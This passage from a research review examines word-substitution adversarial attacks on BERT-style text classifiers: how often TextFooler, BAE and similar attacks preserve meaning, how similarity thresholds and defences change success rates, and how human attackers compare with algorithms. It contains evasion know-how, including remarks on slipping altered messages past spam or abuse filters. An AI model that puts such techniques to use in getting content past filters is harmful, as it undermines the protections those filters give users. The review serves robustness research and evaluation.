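P(valid attack) ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

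For TextFooler, q is 24%, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 0.24² = 5.8% with two changed words and 0.24³ = 1.4% with three. Based on the number of words the attacks actually changed, the estimated share of valid attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. By this estimate, 96% to 99% of the successful attacks changed the meaning.

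These percentages are based on 100 substitutions per attack. If 24 of 100 sampled substitutions are valid, the true share is plausibly between 16% and 34%. At 34%, the probability that all three substitutions in a text are valid would be 3.9% instead of 1.4%.

The formula also assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but argue that the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. They expect readers who see several changes at once to be less willing to accept the text, even if each change is acceptable alone. They also note that all the attacks except PWWS choose the last replacement for its sentence similarity, which makes it milder than the earlier ones. But when an attack changes only one word, that word is the last replacement and should be better than average, so the estimate for these attacks seems more likely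 to be too low. Attacks that change one or two words probably account for most of the 4%.

Valid substitutions may also cluster in certain texts, for example those whose salient words have many good synonyms. In the extreme case, where each text contains either only valid substitutions or only invalid ones, about 24% of TextFooler's three-word attacks would be valid, instead of 1.4%. This possibility makes the 96% figure less certain, but even in the extreme case about three-quarters of those attacks would change the meaning.

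### Stricter similarity thresholds

The TextAttack version of TextFooler compares each new text with the previous one, so its sentence-similarity threshold limits the size of each change but not the total distance from the original. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.878, which allows an angle of up to 28.6 degrees between the two sentence vectors. Three changes in the same direction could move the vector almost 86 degrees from the original, to a cosine similarity of only 0.07, and still pass every check. Real changes seldom all go in the same direction, but TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News item, so the final text can still drift far from the original.

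Hauser and colleagues corrected the comparison and then raised the thresholds. The table gives TextFooler's success rates against BERT.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Text used for comparison | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.52% | 42.59% |
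| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.51% | 11.09% |

Checking the altered text's similarity to its previous version barely limited the attack, but checking it against the original text with the same thresholds cut the success rate on AG News by 60 percentage points.

Morris and colleagues had reached a similar result a year earlier. Their judges rated, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers proposed as a minimum. The researchers then used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds, 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker, LanguageTool. Later studies of detectors used this tighter version of TextFooler, called TF-adj.

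| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5): TextFooler | Meaning preserved (1–5): TF-adj | Success rate: TextFooler | Success rate: TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word-similarity threshold reduced TF-adj's success rate the most. Removing it raised the rate on IMDb from 13.9% to 87.1%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 45.0% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%. A more thorough search hardly helped. On short film reviews, the genetic attack's search method succeeded on 12.0% of texts under the same strict limits, even though it used over 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TF-adj.

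Both studies conclude that BERT is much more robust to real synonyms than the published success rates suggest. However, a higher similarity threshold also leaves an attack fewer candidate words, which lowers its success rate whatever the words mean. When Hauser and colleagues set a word-similarity threshold of 0.5 for the other three attacks, success rates on AG News fell from 65% to 16% for PWWS, from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack and from 14% to 0.3% for BAE. They attribute BAE's drop to how few of the words proposed by BERT also pass both similarity checks. A control that randomly cuts candidate sets to the same size, like the one Lu and colleagues used for frequency, would show how much of the drop comes from meaning.

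The thresholds can also be too strict. Hauser and colleagues found that substitutions with higher word or sentence similarity were more likely to be valid, but the workers also accepted some that scored below the thresholds Morris and colleagues set. TF-adj therefore rejects some good synonyms that might have fooled BERT.

Still, TF-adj found successful attacks that most readers would accept. BERT rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but rated it positive when "film" became "films". TextFooler's low share of valid attacks does not rule out such cases, because TextFooler replaces each word with the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence until the decision flips, even if a closer synonym might have been enough.

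### What cosine similarity misses

Chiang and Lee studied why poor replacements get through. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items and used WordNet to classify 30 candidate replacements for each. On average, a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings included 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the word, 1.01 synonyms for another sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 had none of these relations to it. BERT's top 30 predictions for a masked word were worse, with an average of 0.08 right-sense synonyms and 0.06 antonyms.

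WordNet is a strict standard for synonyms. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", it lists only "commend" as a synonym in the right sense, so "endorse" would count here as unrelated, though many readers would accept it. But even if several of the 27 other words were acceptable, a word drawn at random from such a list would usually change the meaning. The poor ratings in the crowd study may therefore reflect the candidate sets more than any tendency of BERT to fail on words with the wrong meaning.

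An attack can produce good texts from a bad list of replacement words if its checks remove the bad words. Chiang and Lee tested whether a threshold on word similarity could separate synonyms with the right sense from other kinds of replacement. They scored this filter by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing.

| Replacement to be filtered out | Score |
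|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym for another sense | 0.627 |
| Other form of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitted embeddings are designed to push antonyms apart, so the filter catches nearly all antonyms. It does little better than guessing at catching synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, because each word has one vector for all its senses. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in "the agent recommends not to travel" but not in a film review, and the pair's similarity score is the same in both. Other forms of the same word score higher than true synonyms, so raising the threshold favours changes such as "recommend" to "recommends".

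These changes keep the meaning but often break the grammar, and Chiang and Lee found many of them in TF-adj's output. To test LanguageTool, they took 1,039 correct news items and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per item. Some of TF-adj's remaining successes may therefore depend on the grammar checker missing errors. The attack on "film" does not, since "Skip the films" is grammatical.

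Sentence similarity has the opposite weakness with antonyms. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per news item and measured the similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, comparing only the words around each change, as TextFooler does. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, and synonyms that fit the word's sense in context scored no higher than synonyms of its other senses. Even when they replaced ten words with random common words, the similarity was still roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their thresholds at 0.85 or lower. Scores were higher still when they compared the whole text. Most encoders aren't trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, so a sentence similarity check will probably accept the antonyms that BERT sometimes proposes in attacks such as BAE.

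*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that an attack must both fool the classifier and pass the similarity checker, which is also a model, so some apparent successes may be the checker's mistakes. The paper measures this by attacking the checker directly. According to Chiang and Lee, the method swaps words for their antonyms and looks for the versions that the sentence encoder rates as most similar to the original.

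### Does an attacker need exact synonyms?

Someone trying to get a text past a filter may not care whether every replacement is a synonym. An abusive message has to remain abusive, and an advertisement has to sell the same product, but readers may accept many other small changes. For sentiment classifiers, the equivalent test is whether readers would still give the text its original class.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, applied this test to nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Their 378 participants read altered and unaltered film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words and marked each as positive or negative. They correctly classified 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. They also compared some altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 4.

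The next table sets the results for four of these attacks beside the ratings in context from the crowd study above.

| Attack | Single substitutions, in context (1–7) | Meaning of whole text preserved (1–4) | Readers who chose the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 2.47 | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 2.09 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 2.07 | 71.1% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 1.70 | 55.4% |

The attacks rank in the same order on all three measures, although the two studies used different texts and questions. But the number of attacks that count as valid depends heavily on the measure. About 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning by the strict standard of Hauser and colleagues. Yet TextFooler's texts did not differ significantly from unaltered reviews when measured by the class that readers assigned. A noun in a review can be replaced with "films" or "motorbikes" without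 changing whether the writer liked it.

BAE does badly by either standard. With two classes, 55% is close to chance, so the classifier's new decision often matched the reader's. Counting such texts as classifier errors overstates BAE's success.

Readers may also suspect that a text has been altered. The participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that this makes existing attacks impractical where people read the result, since a phishing email with strange wording is less likely to deceive anyone. How natural the text must seem again depends on the situation. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download pirated documents, who know that the uploader has altered the file to get it past a filter and don't mind as long as they can still understand it.

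A developer who wants to know whether BERT treats synonyms alike needs the strict standard, while a standard based on what readers do with the message is more useful to someone running a spam filter. The test used only short reviews and concerned only sentiment. A news article may keep its topic through even larger changes of meaning, because an article about a football match is still about sport if a substitution changes which team won.

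### Training on loosely similar words

Hauser and colleagues also tested whether BERT could learn to tolerate the loose replacements. During training, their method uses gradients to find the 40% of words in each text that matter most to the classifier, leaving out function words. It replaces each with a word whose similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and trains the classifier on the altered copy as well as the original. The chance of choosing a candidate v for the word w is

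P(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / the sum of the same quantity over all candidates.

If three candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the method chooses them with probabilities of 11%, 33% and 56%. It favours less similar words because the attacks do.

When the trained classifier receives a text, the method also makes eight versions of it. In each version, it randomly replaces 40% of the non-function words with similar words. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each class across the eight versions.

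| Defence | AG News: accuracy | AG News: TextFooler's success | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Altered training copies | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Eight versions | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |
| Both | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

The altered copies alone prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks on Yelp and over a third on AG News, with almost no loss of accuracy. They also took little time to make. Training on AG News took five and a half hours, compared with 160 hours for a method that generates real attacks during training. The slower method protected better on AG News, where TextFooler's success rate fell to 34.5%, but worse on Yelp, where the researchers stopped it early.

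Hauser and colleagues infer from the effect of the altered copies that attacks succeed by feeding BERT words unlike those in its training data. That effect fits the results on rare words at least as well as it fits a change of meaning, because the copies make BERT familiar with words it had seldom seen. The copies keep the original class even when a replacement distorts the text, so they may also teach BERT to ignore some real differences in meaning. BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts shows no sign of this, but it doesn't test for it directly.

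The results with eight versions are weaker evidence about which words fool BERT, because many kinds of change can reverse a successful attack. Masking a random 5% of the words in each text also undid about 60% of the attacks. In addition, the attacks could not query the combined system, whereas a real attacker could. Wang and colleagues did allow such queries when they tested their own random-substitution detector, and it still performed well, but they ran that test on a convolutional network.

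### Similarity checks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use automatic scores as evidence that an attack preserves meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tests attacks on language models that review scientific papers. It measures similarity with BERTScore, which is based on BERT's word vectors, and reports scores of 0.99 for TextFooler and 0.98 for BERT-Attack. It also says most of the changes preserve meaning. But the attacks left most of each paper untouched, so a score computed over the whole text would be high even if every replacement changed the meaning.

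*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) presents another attack, which takes replacements from a masked language model and can also delete words. It did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of the sampled texts kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% made no sense. All the samples came from a fact-checking task, in which one wrong name or number can make a claim false. In addition, 96% targeted a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks, which may have required more drastic changes than an easier target would.

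*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) avoids the drift in TextFooler by comparing each altered text with the original and stopping when the similarity falls below a threshold, though it still relies on a similarity score. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) instead uses a language model to rate the similarity of the two texts from 1 to 10. Raising the required rating keeps the altered text closer to the original, but the attack succeeds less often. Morris and colleagues found the same trade-off with cosine thresholds.

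*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another. This should catch antonyms better than cosine similarity does, since "the food was bad" contradicts "the food was good" even though the two share most of their words. Morris and colleagues found that 38% of altered texts had new grammatical errors, but the paper, citing this figure to support its choice of model, misreports it as the share of texts whose meaning changed.

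*perturber* (2026), an October paper on a service that rewrites texts without changing their meaning, combines a language-model judge with edit distance, which measures how much the wording changed. Edit distance guards against a judge that approves texts merely because they are almost identical. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, compared 313 pairs of texts covering several kinds of change. It rated all the pairs that differed only in formatting as having the same meaning, but only 74% of those with changes to individual words. These word changes were not chosen to fool a classifier, so even ordinary word substitution seems to alter the meaning fairly often.

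## Replacements chosen by people: what separates success from failure

When people substitute the words themselves, they choose replacements from their own vocabulary and can see which words suit the sentence. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had crowd workers attack a film-review classifier this way in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021). In a 2022 study, Mozes and colleagues used both the successful and failed attempts to look for word properties that separate the two.

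### The crowd experiment

The researchers recruited 43 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers tried to fool RoBERTa, a classifier trained on IMDb reviews that was 93.8% accurate. In the main task, each worker received four reviews and changed single words in each review until RoBERTa misclassified it. Workers could not add or delete words, and the researchers told them to preserve the meaning and grammar. After every change, the screen showed RoBERTa's new decision and confidence, and coloured each word by its saliency, which the researchers computed by replacing the word with an out-of-vocabulary one. Workers had to submit at least 15 versions of each review.

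Three practice tasks came first. The success rates for all four suggest which part of the job is hard.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write a review that RoBERTa classifies correctly | 90% |
| Write a review that RoBERTa misclassifies | 80% |
| Change words in an existing review, without rules | 86% |
| Change words, preserving meaning and grammar | 48.8% |

The rules about meaning and grammar cut the success rate by 37 percentage points, even though the workers had more practice by then. The main task took them almost two hours on average. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did even worse than the crowd workers, possibly because they followed the rules more strictly.

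The researchers then ran four automatic attacks from the TextAttack toolkit on the same 170 reviews. The last two columns of the table give averages for successful texts that kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Texts with more grammatical errors | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 34.7% | 7.5% | 10.9 |
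| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 37.1% | 6.9% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 56.5% | 8.4% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 92.4% | 4.0% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 22.4% | 5.4% | 140,956 |

### How other readers rated the results

A separate group of 120 people rated the sentiment of the texts from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and another 120 rated how natural they sounded. Texts received between three and four ratings on average. A text counted as keeping its sentiment if its average rating fell on the same side of 3 as its original class.

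Only 58% of the workers' successful texts passed this test. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all reviews on which an attacker both fooled RoBERTa and kept the sentiment. That share is about 28% for people, 33% for the genetic attack, 35% for BAE, 82% for SememePSO and 92% for TextFooler. The figures are approximate because the researchers left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3. Even so, people produced fewer valid successes than any of the automatic attacks.

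An example from the study shows how lenient the sentiment test is. A reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" they had ever seen. A worker changed the word to "simplest", TextFooler to "neatest", SememePSO to "deepest" and BAE to "liest", a word fragment. RoBERTa rated all four versions positive. None of these words means "dullest", but the rest of the review was so negative that the raters gave every version an average of 1.4 or less. All four would probably fail the stricter standard that Hauser and colleagues used for single substitutions.

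The naturalness ratings covered only texts that had kept their sentiment. Successful attacks by people lowered the rating by 0.50 points, compared with 0.67 for TextFooler and about 0.2 for BAE and SememePSO. The genetic attack's texts scored 0.16 points higher than the originals. None of the automatic attacks differed significantly from people, but the samples were small. The gap between people and the genetic attack has a Cohen's d of 0.55 (confidence interval −0.12 to 1.22), so the genetic attack could have a large advantage or none.

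### Why people needed so few queries

Workers needed 10.9 queries on average for a valid success, while SememePSO needed 140,956. The workers' count excludes the queries used to compute the saliency colours, which is one per word. Colouring a 250-word review once therefore takes about 250 queries, close to BAE's total. Query counts for TextFooler and BAE normally include the queries used for their own saliency rankings.

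The averages also cover different reviews. People succeeded on about half of the reviews, probably the easier half, whereas SememePSO succeeded on all of them, so its average includes the queries it used on the hardest. The researchers suggest limiting the automatic attacks to as few attempts as people had, but they did not run that test.

Even with these corrections, SememePSO needed far more queries than people did. Its search tests many altered texts at every step, whereas a person can rule out most words without submitting them. If people know which words will work, we should be able to learn something about the classifier from the properties of their successful replacements.

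### Comparing successful attempts with failed ones

For the 2022 analysis, Mozes and colleagues kept only texts whose sentiment had not changed, and looked at every pair of original word and replacement. People produced 1,303 of these pairs, and the automatic attacks produced 6,811. The table gives separate averages for pairs from successful and failed texts. SememePSO has no entries for failure because it never failed.

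| Attacker | Fall in log frequency: success | Fall in log frequency: failure | Cosine distance: success | Cosine distance: failure | Replacements in sentiment lexicon: success | Replacements in sentiment lexicon: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 24.0% | 19.3% |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Genetic | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 15.7% | 14.0% |
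| BAE | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | – | 0.66 | – | 20.8% | – |

They tested each property with an analysis of variance, a method for judging whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce, given the spread within each group. They used it to check whether the attackers differed from one another, whether successes differed from failures, and whether the gap between success and failure depended on the attacker.

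TextFooler failed on only one of the 170 reviews, after changing 40% of its words, so every figure for its failures describes that single review. Only people, the genetic attack and BAE failed often enough for a meaningful comparison between their successes and failures.

### Word frequency

People's replacement words were only slightly rarer than the words they replaced. Word frequency fell by an average of 0.6 log units, so the original word was about 1.8 times as common as its replacement, compared with 12 times for TextFooler. Cohen's d was 0.2 for people and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the automatic attacks. The change in frequency varied widely between word pairs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 log units. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, about two in five of people's replacements were more common than the original word.

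In some of the pairs with the largest falls in frequency, automatic attacks replaced common words with rare ones. TextFooler replaced "good" with the Spanish word "buen" and "story" with "escudos", a former Portuguese currency, and SememePSO replaced "movie" with "cancan". People also made odd choices, such as "buttery" for "of", but many of their replacements were about as common as the original words, such as "producers" for "makers".

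The attackers differed significantly in how far they lowered word frequency, but successful attempts did not differ from failed ones.

Rarity may still help. Both the successful and the failed texts contain words that an attack had already picked for their effect on RoBERTa. If rare words are more effective, the attack will have used them in both groups, and the average fall in word frequency will look the same. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling which candidates the attacks could use, and found that rarer ones worked better. The result for people does show that they can fool RoBERTa with words about as common as the originals, as some automatic attacks on BERT had suggested.

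### Distance in meaning

Cosine distance differed most clearly between people's successful and failed attempts. In counter-fitted embeddings, the original word and its replacement were 0.52 apart on average in successful attempts and 0.44 apart in failed ones, a standardized difference (d) of about 0.4. The analysis of variance found an overall effect of success that varied by attacker. The genetic attack showed no difference, and BAE showed almost none.

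Mozes and colleagues then compared all successful pairs with all failed pairs, regardless of attacker, and found a highly significant difference in distance. But SememePSO contributed 724 pairs with an average distance of 0.66, all of them successful. The genetic attack, whose pairs average only 0.44, failed on most reviews and changed about twice as many words when it failed, so it supplied many of the failed pairs. The pooled difference would therefore exist even if distance had no effect within any attack. The figures for people alone are better evidence, although the study reports no separate test for them.

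People may succeed more often with distant words because such words change the meaning more. Their pairs included "love" and "hate", "best" and "worst", and "bad" and "great", and counter-fitted embeddings push antonyms far apart. Raters still recognised the original sentiment in these reviews, since a long review can keep its overall sentiment when one word is reversed. But a classifier should become less sure when "great" replaces "bad".

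The difference was smaller with ordinary GloVe vectors, which do not push antonyms apart, and the averages for people were 0.49 and 0.45. This fits the idea that reversals of meaning account for part of the difference.

The distances are less reliable for two reasons. BAE's figures cover only 940 of its 1,623 pairs because the rest included words without vectors, and fragments such as "liest" are the most likely to be missing. TextFooler's average distance is 0.57, although the toolkit's limit should keep it to 0.5 or less. The 2022 study therefore presumably used different counter-fitted vectors from the toolkit's, and its distances can't be compared directly with an attack's thresholds.

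Measured by sentence similarity, however, people's successful texts were slightly further from the original than their failed ones (0.043 against 0.031). For BAE and the genetic attack, failed texts were more than twice as far from the original as successful ones. Those two attacks keep changing words when they fail. BAE changed 9.6% of the words in failed texts and 4.0% in successful ones. People changed 8.6% and 7.5%, so the point at which the attacker stopped distorts their comparison less.

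### Saliency, sentiment and position

People's success had a correlation of 0.26 with the average saliency of the words they replaced. This figure comes from a single calculation over whole reviews, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. The reported p-value implies a sample of about 110 reviews, which gives a plausible range of about 0.08 to 0.43, so the relationship could be very weak or moderately strong.

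Within an attempt, RoBERTa's confidence also tended to fall further when the replaced word was more salient, but the correlation was only 0.12. This may be partly because saliency measures the effect of removing a word, while an attacker also has to find a replacement that doesn't restore the lost evidence.

The order in which workers replaced words had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the words' saliency, which was shown by the brightness of their colours. Workers could switch the colours off, and nobody recorded whether they looked at them.

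In film reviews, people's successful and failed substitutions did not differ significantly in how often they removed or introduced words from a sentiment lexicon, such as "like" and "great". About 23% of the words that people replaced were in the lexicon, compared with 16% to 22% for the automatic attacks, and only the difference from BAE was significant. People's replacement words were also more likely to be in the lexicon than those of TextFooler, the genetic attack and BAE. The measure only records whether a word is in the lexicon, so replacing "awful" with "terrible" counts the same as replacing it with "terrific", although the two changes have very different effects on a classifier.

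Mozes and colleagues measured the position of each replaced word as a percentage of the text's length, so the third word of ten is at 30%. People, TextFooler and SememePSO replaced more words near the beginning and end of reviews, while BAE and the genetic attack spread their changes evenly. The preference may exist because reviewers often give their verdict in the opening or closing lines. The difference between BAE and TextFooler is surprising, since both rank words by saliency. It may arise because BAE fails much more often, and a failed attempt continues through the whole text.

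The preference gave people no clear advantage, since their changes lowered RoBERTa's confidence by similar amounts at the start, middle and end of a review. The order in which they made the changes mattered more, with the first few having the largest effects and a sharp drop after about the sixth. Workers may have tried their best ideas first, or the classifier's label may have flipped after a few changes on the easier reviews, so that only harder reviews received later changes.

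### Word pairs from the same review

The tests of frequency, distance and sentiment treated every word pair as a separate observation. But the same worker chose all the replacements in a given review, each worker attacked four reviews, and all the pairs in a review have the same outcome.

Statisticians estimate how much information such grouped data really contain with the formula

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

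where N is the number of pairs, m is the number of pairs per review and ρ measures how alike the pairs from one review are. People supplied 990 pairs with known distances, or about nine per review. If ρ is 0.2, the effective number is 990/2.6, or about 380. By a rough calculation, the gap between 0.52 and 0.44 would still be about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The weaker differences between attacks could disappear.

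Leaving out texts that had lost their sentiment removed 42% of people's successes but only 10% of their failures. The removed successes probably contained the largest changes of meaning, so without this step the gap in distance would likely be wider.

All the results come from one classifier and 170 film reviews, and the tests combine positive and negative reviews. Mozes and colleagues did not examine part of speech, and they had no information about the workers' command of English. They suggest repeating the study on news or academic writing, where good replacements may be harder to find.

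### People and algorithms attacking together

People in the crowd experiment saw saliency colours but got no suggestions for replacement words. In earlier studies, people and software had already worked together more closely. In *Challenge AI Mind* (2018), crowd workers tried to fool a sentiment classifier while seeing explanations from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a decision. *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation* (2019) describes a dashboard where an analyst follows an automatic attack and either picks replacements from a chart or types in new ones.

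You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, compared four ways of attacking RoBERTa: an automatic attack alone, a person alone, a person choosing from the attack's candidates for up to five words, and a person writing freely with a saliency map that updated as the text changed. The automatic attack was BAE, PWWS or TextFooler.

In one example, a review of a road-trip film mentioned "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer". PWWS replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate", a synonym for "blue" in the sense of "sad". A person who saw which word the attack had picked wrote "Pabst cheap beer" instead. Both versions changed RoBERTa's classification from positive to negative, with almost the same confidence. The person's version is readable, but "cheap" is not a synonym of anything in the brand name and is probably common in negative reviews. RoBERTa had also been only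 62% confident about the original review, so its decision was easy to change.

In a pilot, You and Lowd made 532 adversarial examples from SST-2. People working alone had the lowest success rate, while people helped by the attack came close to the automatic attack's success rate with fewer queries. The texts people worked on scored higher for grammar and plausibility. But the researchers wrote and rated the texts themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, and their planned study with about 54 participants was still waiting for approval. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) nevertheless cites the pilot as a finding and uses it to justify giving writers of trick questions a similar tool.

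*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) provides firmer evidence that suggestions help. The classifier, DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT), judged whether a character was injured in the next sentence of a story. Contractors had to write a passage that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. The researchers' tool highlighted salient words. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements from a masked language model, starting with those that lowered the injury score most.

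Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a passage that worked without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After the researchers trained the classifier on earlier successes, the times rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. Contractors could also insert words and rewrite freely, so the time saved does not come from substitutions alone, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the highlighting. Suggestions also helped people write questions to fool a question-answering system. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), writers with generated suggestions worked over 30% faster and fooled the system over five times as often.

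Other projects leave the attack to algorithms and use people to reject bad results. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, attacked a Tibetan version of BERT by replacing syllables and words. They discarded texts whose spelling differed too much from the original, then kept only those that all three annotators scored at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Newer Tibetan classifiers got about 56% of the remaining texts right. This arrangement protects the meaning, but people can only choose among words the attack has already proposed.

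People can also look for classifier failures by swapping in words that are not synonyms. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), people and a language model together found 0.83 failures a minute in the systems they tested. One sentiment classifier rated "He was born into a wealthy family" positive and the same sentence with "poor" negative. The swap deliberately reverses the fact, but the change in rating is still a failure because neither sentence expresses an opinion.

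### People against a language model in 2026

In the newest experiment with human attackers, people could rewrite whole texts. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, used a classifier that separates true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. People and the language model Llama 3.3 each had up to ten attempts to reverse the classifier's decision on a story, and received its confidence after each attempt.

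| Attacker | True story made to look invented | Invented story made to look true |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.2% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.2% | 90.6% |

People did about equally well in both directions, while Llama almost always failed in one and succeeded in the other. Text analysis suggests that people targeted specific signs of deception, whereas Llama made general changes that the classifier associates with truth. Averaging over both classes would have hidden Llama's uneven results. The 2022 tests combined positive and negative reviews, so they could have hidden a similar difference if a word property helps an attacker in one direction and hurts in the other.

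The study also avoids two weaknesses of the earlier comparisons. It uses only stories on which the classifier was at least 80% confident, so neither attacker could benefit from texts whose label was already close to changing. Its statistical model allows for some stories being easier to attack than others. Differences between stories accounted for about 22% of the remaining variation in how far a rewrite shifted the classifier's confidence. If word pairs from the same review are alike to a similar degree, a ρ of 0.2 is a reasonable guess for the film-review data.

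People again had more trouble preserving the meaning than Llama did. Independent readers judged whether each rewrite fitted a summary of the original story, and Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 worst human rewrites, almost a quarter of the total, but none of Llama's. People were no longer faster either. To make an invented story look true, they needed an average of 4.2 attempts to reach their best result, while Llama needed 2.4.

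## Part of speech: nouns, verbs and adjectives

Several research groups have counted the nouns, verbs and adjectives involved in automatic attacks, most recently for a 2025 attack on classifiers that detect misinformation.

### Misinformation classifiers in 2025

BeamAttack masks a word and takes the most probable replacements from RoBERTa. It works on several altered versions of the text at once and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence most. It doesn't check part of speech, so its results indicate how often a successful replacement changes the part of speech when no rule prevents it.

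*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* analyses 6,503 successful attacks on an LSTM, BERT and a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks. The classifiers performed five tasks: judging news articles by their style, spotting propaganda, checking facts, detecting rumours on Twitter and detecting false claims about Covid-19. The researchers used a part-of-speech tagger with 17 broad tags to compare each text before and after the attack. Changing "film" to "films" keeps the same tag, but replacing a name with an ordinary noun changes it. The table covers 2,130 attacks that changed a single word and left the number of tags the same.

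| Tags that changed | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 933 | 43.8% |
| One | 851 | 40.0% |
| Two or more | 346 | 16.2% |

Many attacks succeeded without changing the part of speech. The other 56% did change it, but that figure probably overstates the damage to grammar. Common changes were between names and ordinary nouns, and between symbols and punctuation marks, which often leave sentence structure intact.

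In propaganda detection, where the texts come from news articles, 58% of attacks changed no part-of-speech tags. Rumour detection had more attacks that changed two or three tags, and some that changed seven or eight. Its texts are Twitter threads full of links and user names, which probably make it harder for RoBERTa to find a grammatical replacement.

These figures are not compared with the words that BeamAttack tried and rejected. If 56% of all the words RoBERTa proposed would have changed a tag, then successful substitutions are no more likely to change a tag than the proposals overall.

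The researchers also measured the word substitution rate, the share of a text's words that an attack changed. It averaged 4.8% for the style task, or about 15 words in the average 314-word article. They suggest that attacks need to change a smaller share of the words in long texts. But the rate was also comparatively low for fact-checking, where texts average 47 words, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

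Attacks that needed only one to three changes were most common against the LSTM and least common against RoBERTa. The order was reversed for attacks with four or more changes. The tag counts cover only one-word attacks, so they reflect the LSTM more than the RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks.

### Which words attacks replace in news items

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented CLARE, an attack that uses a masked language model to replace words, insert new ones or merge two words into one. When CLARE attacked a BERT classifier for AG News, 64% of the words it replaced were nouns, 17% were adjectives and 7% were verbs. About 48% of its insertions were in noun phrases. Its merges provide no evidence of a preference for nouns because CLARE is allowed to merge only noun phrases.

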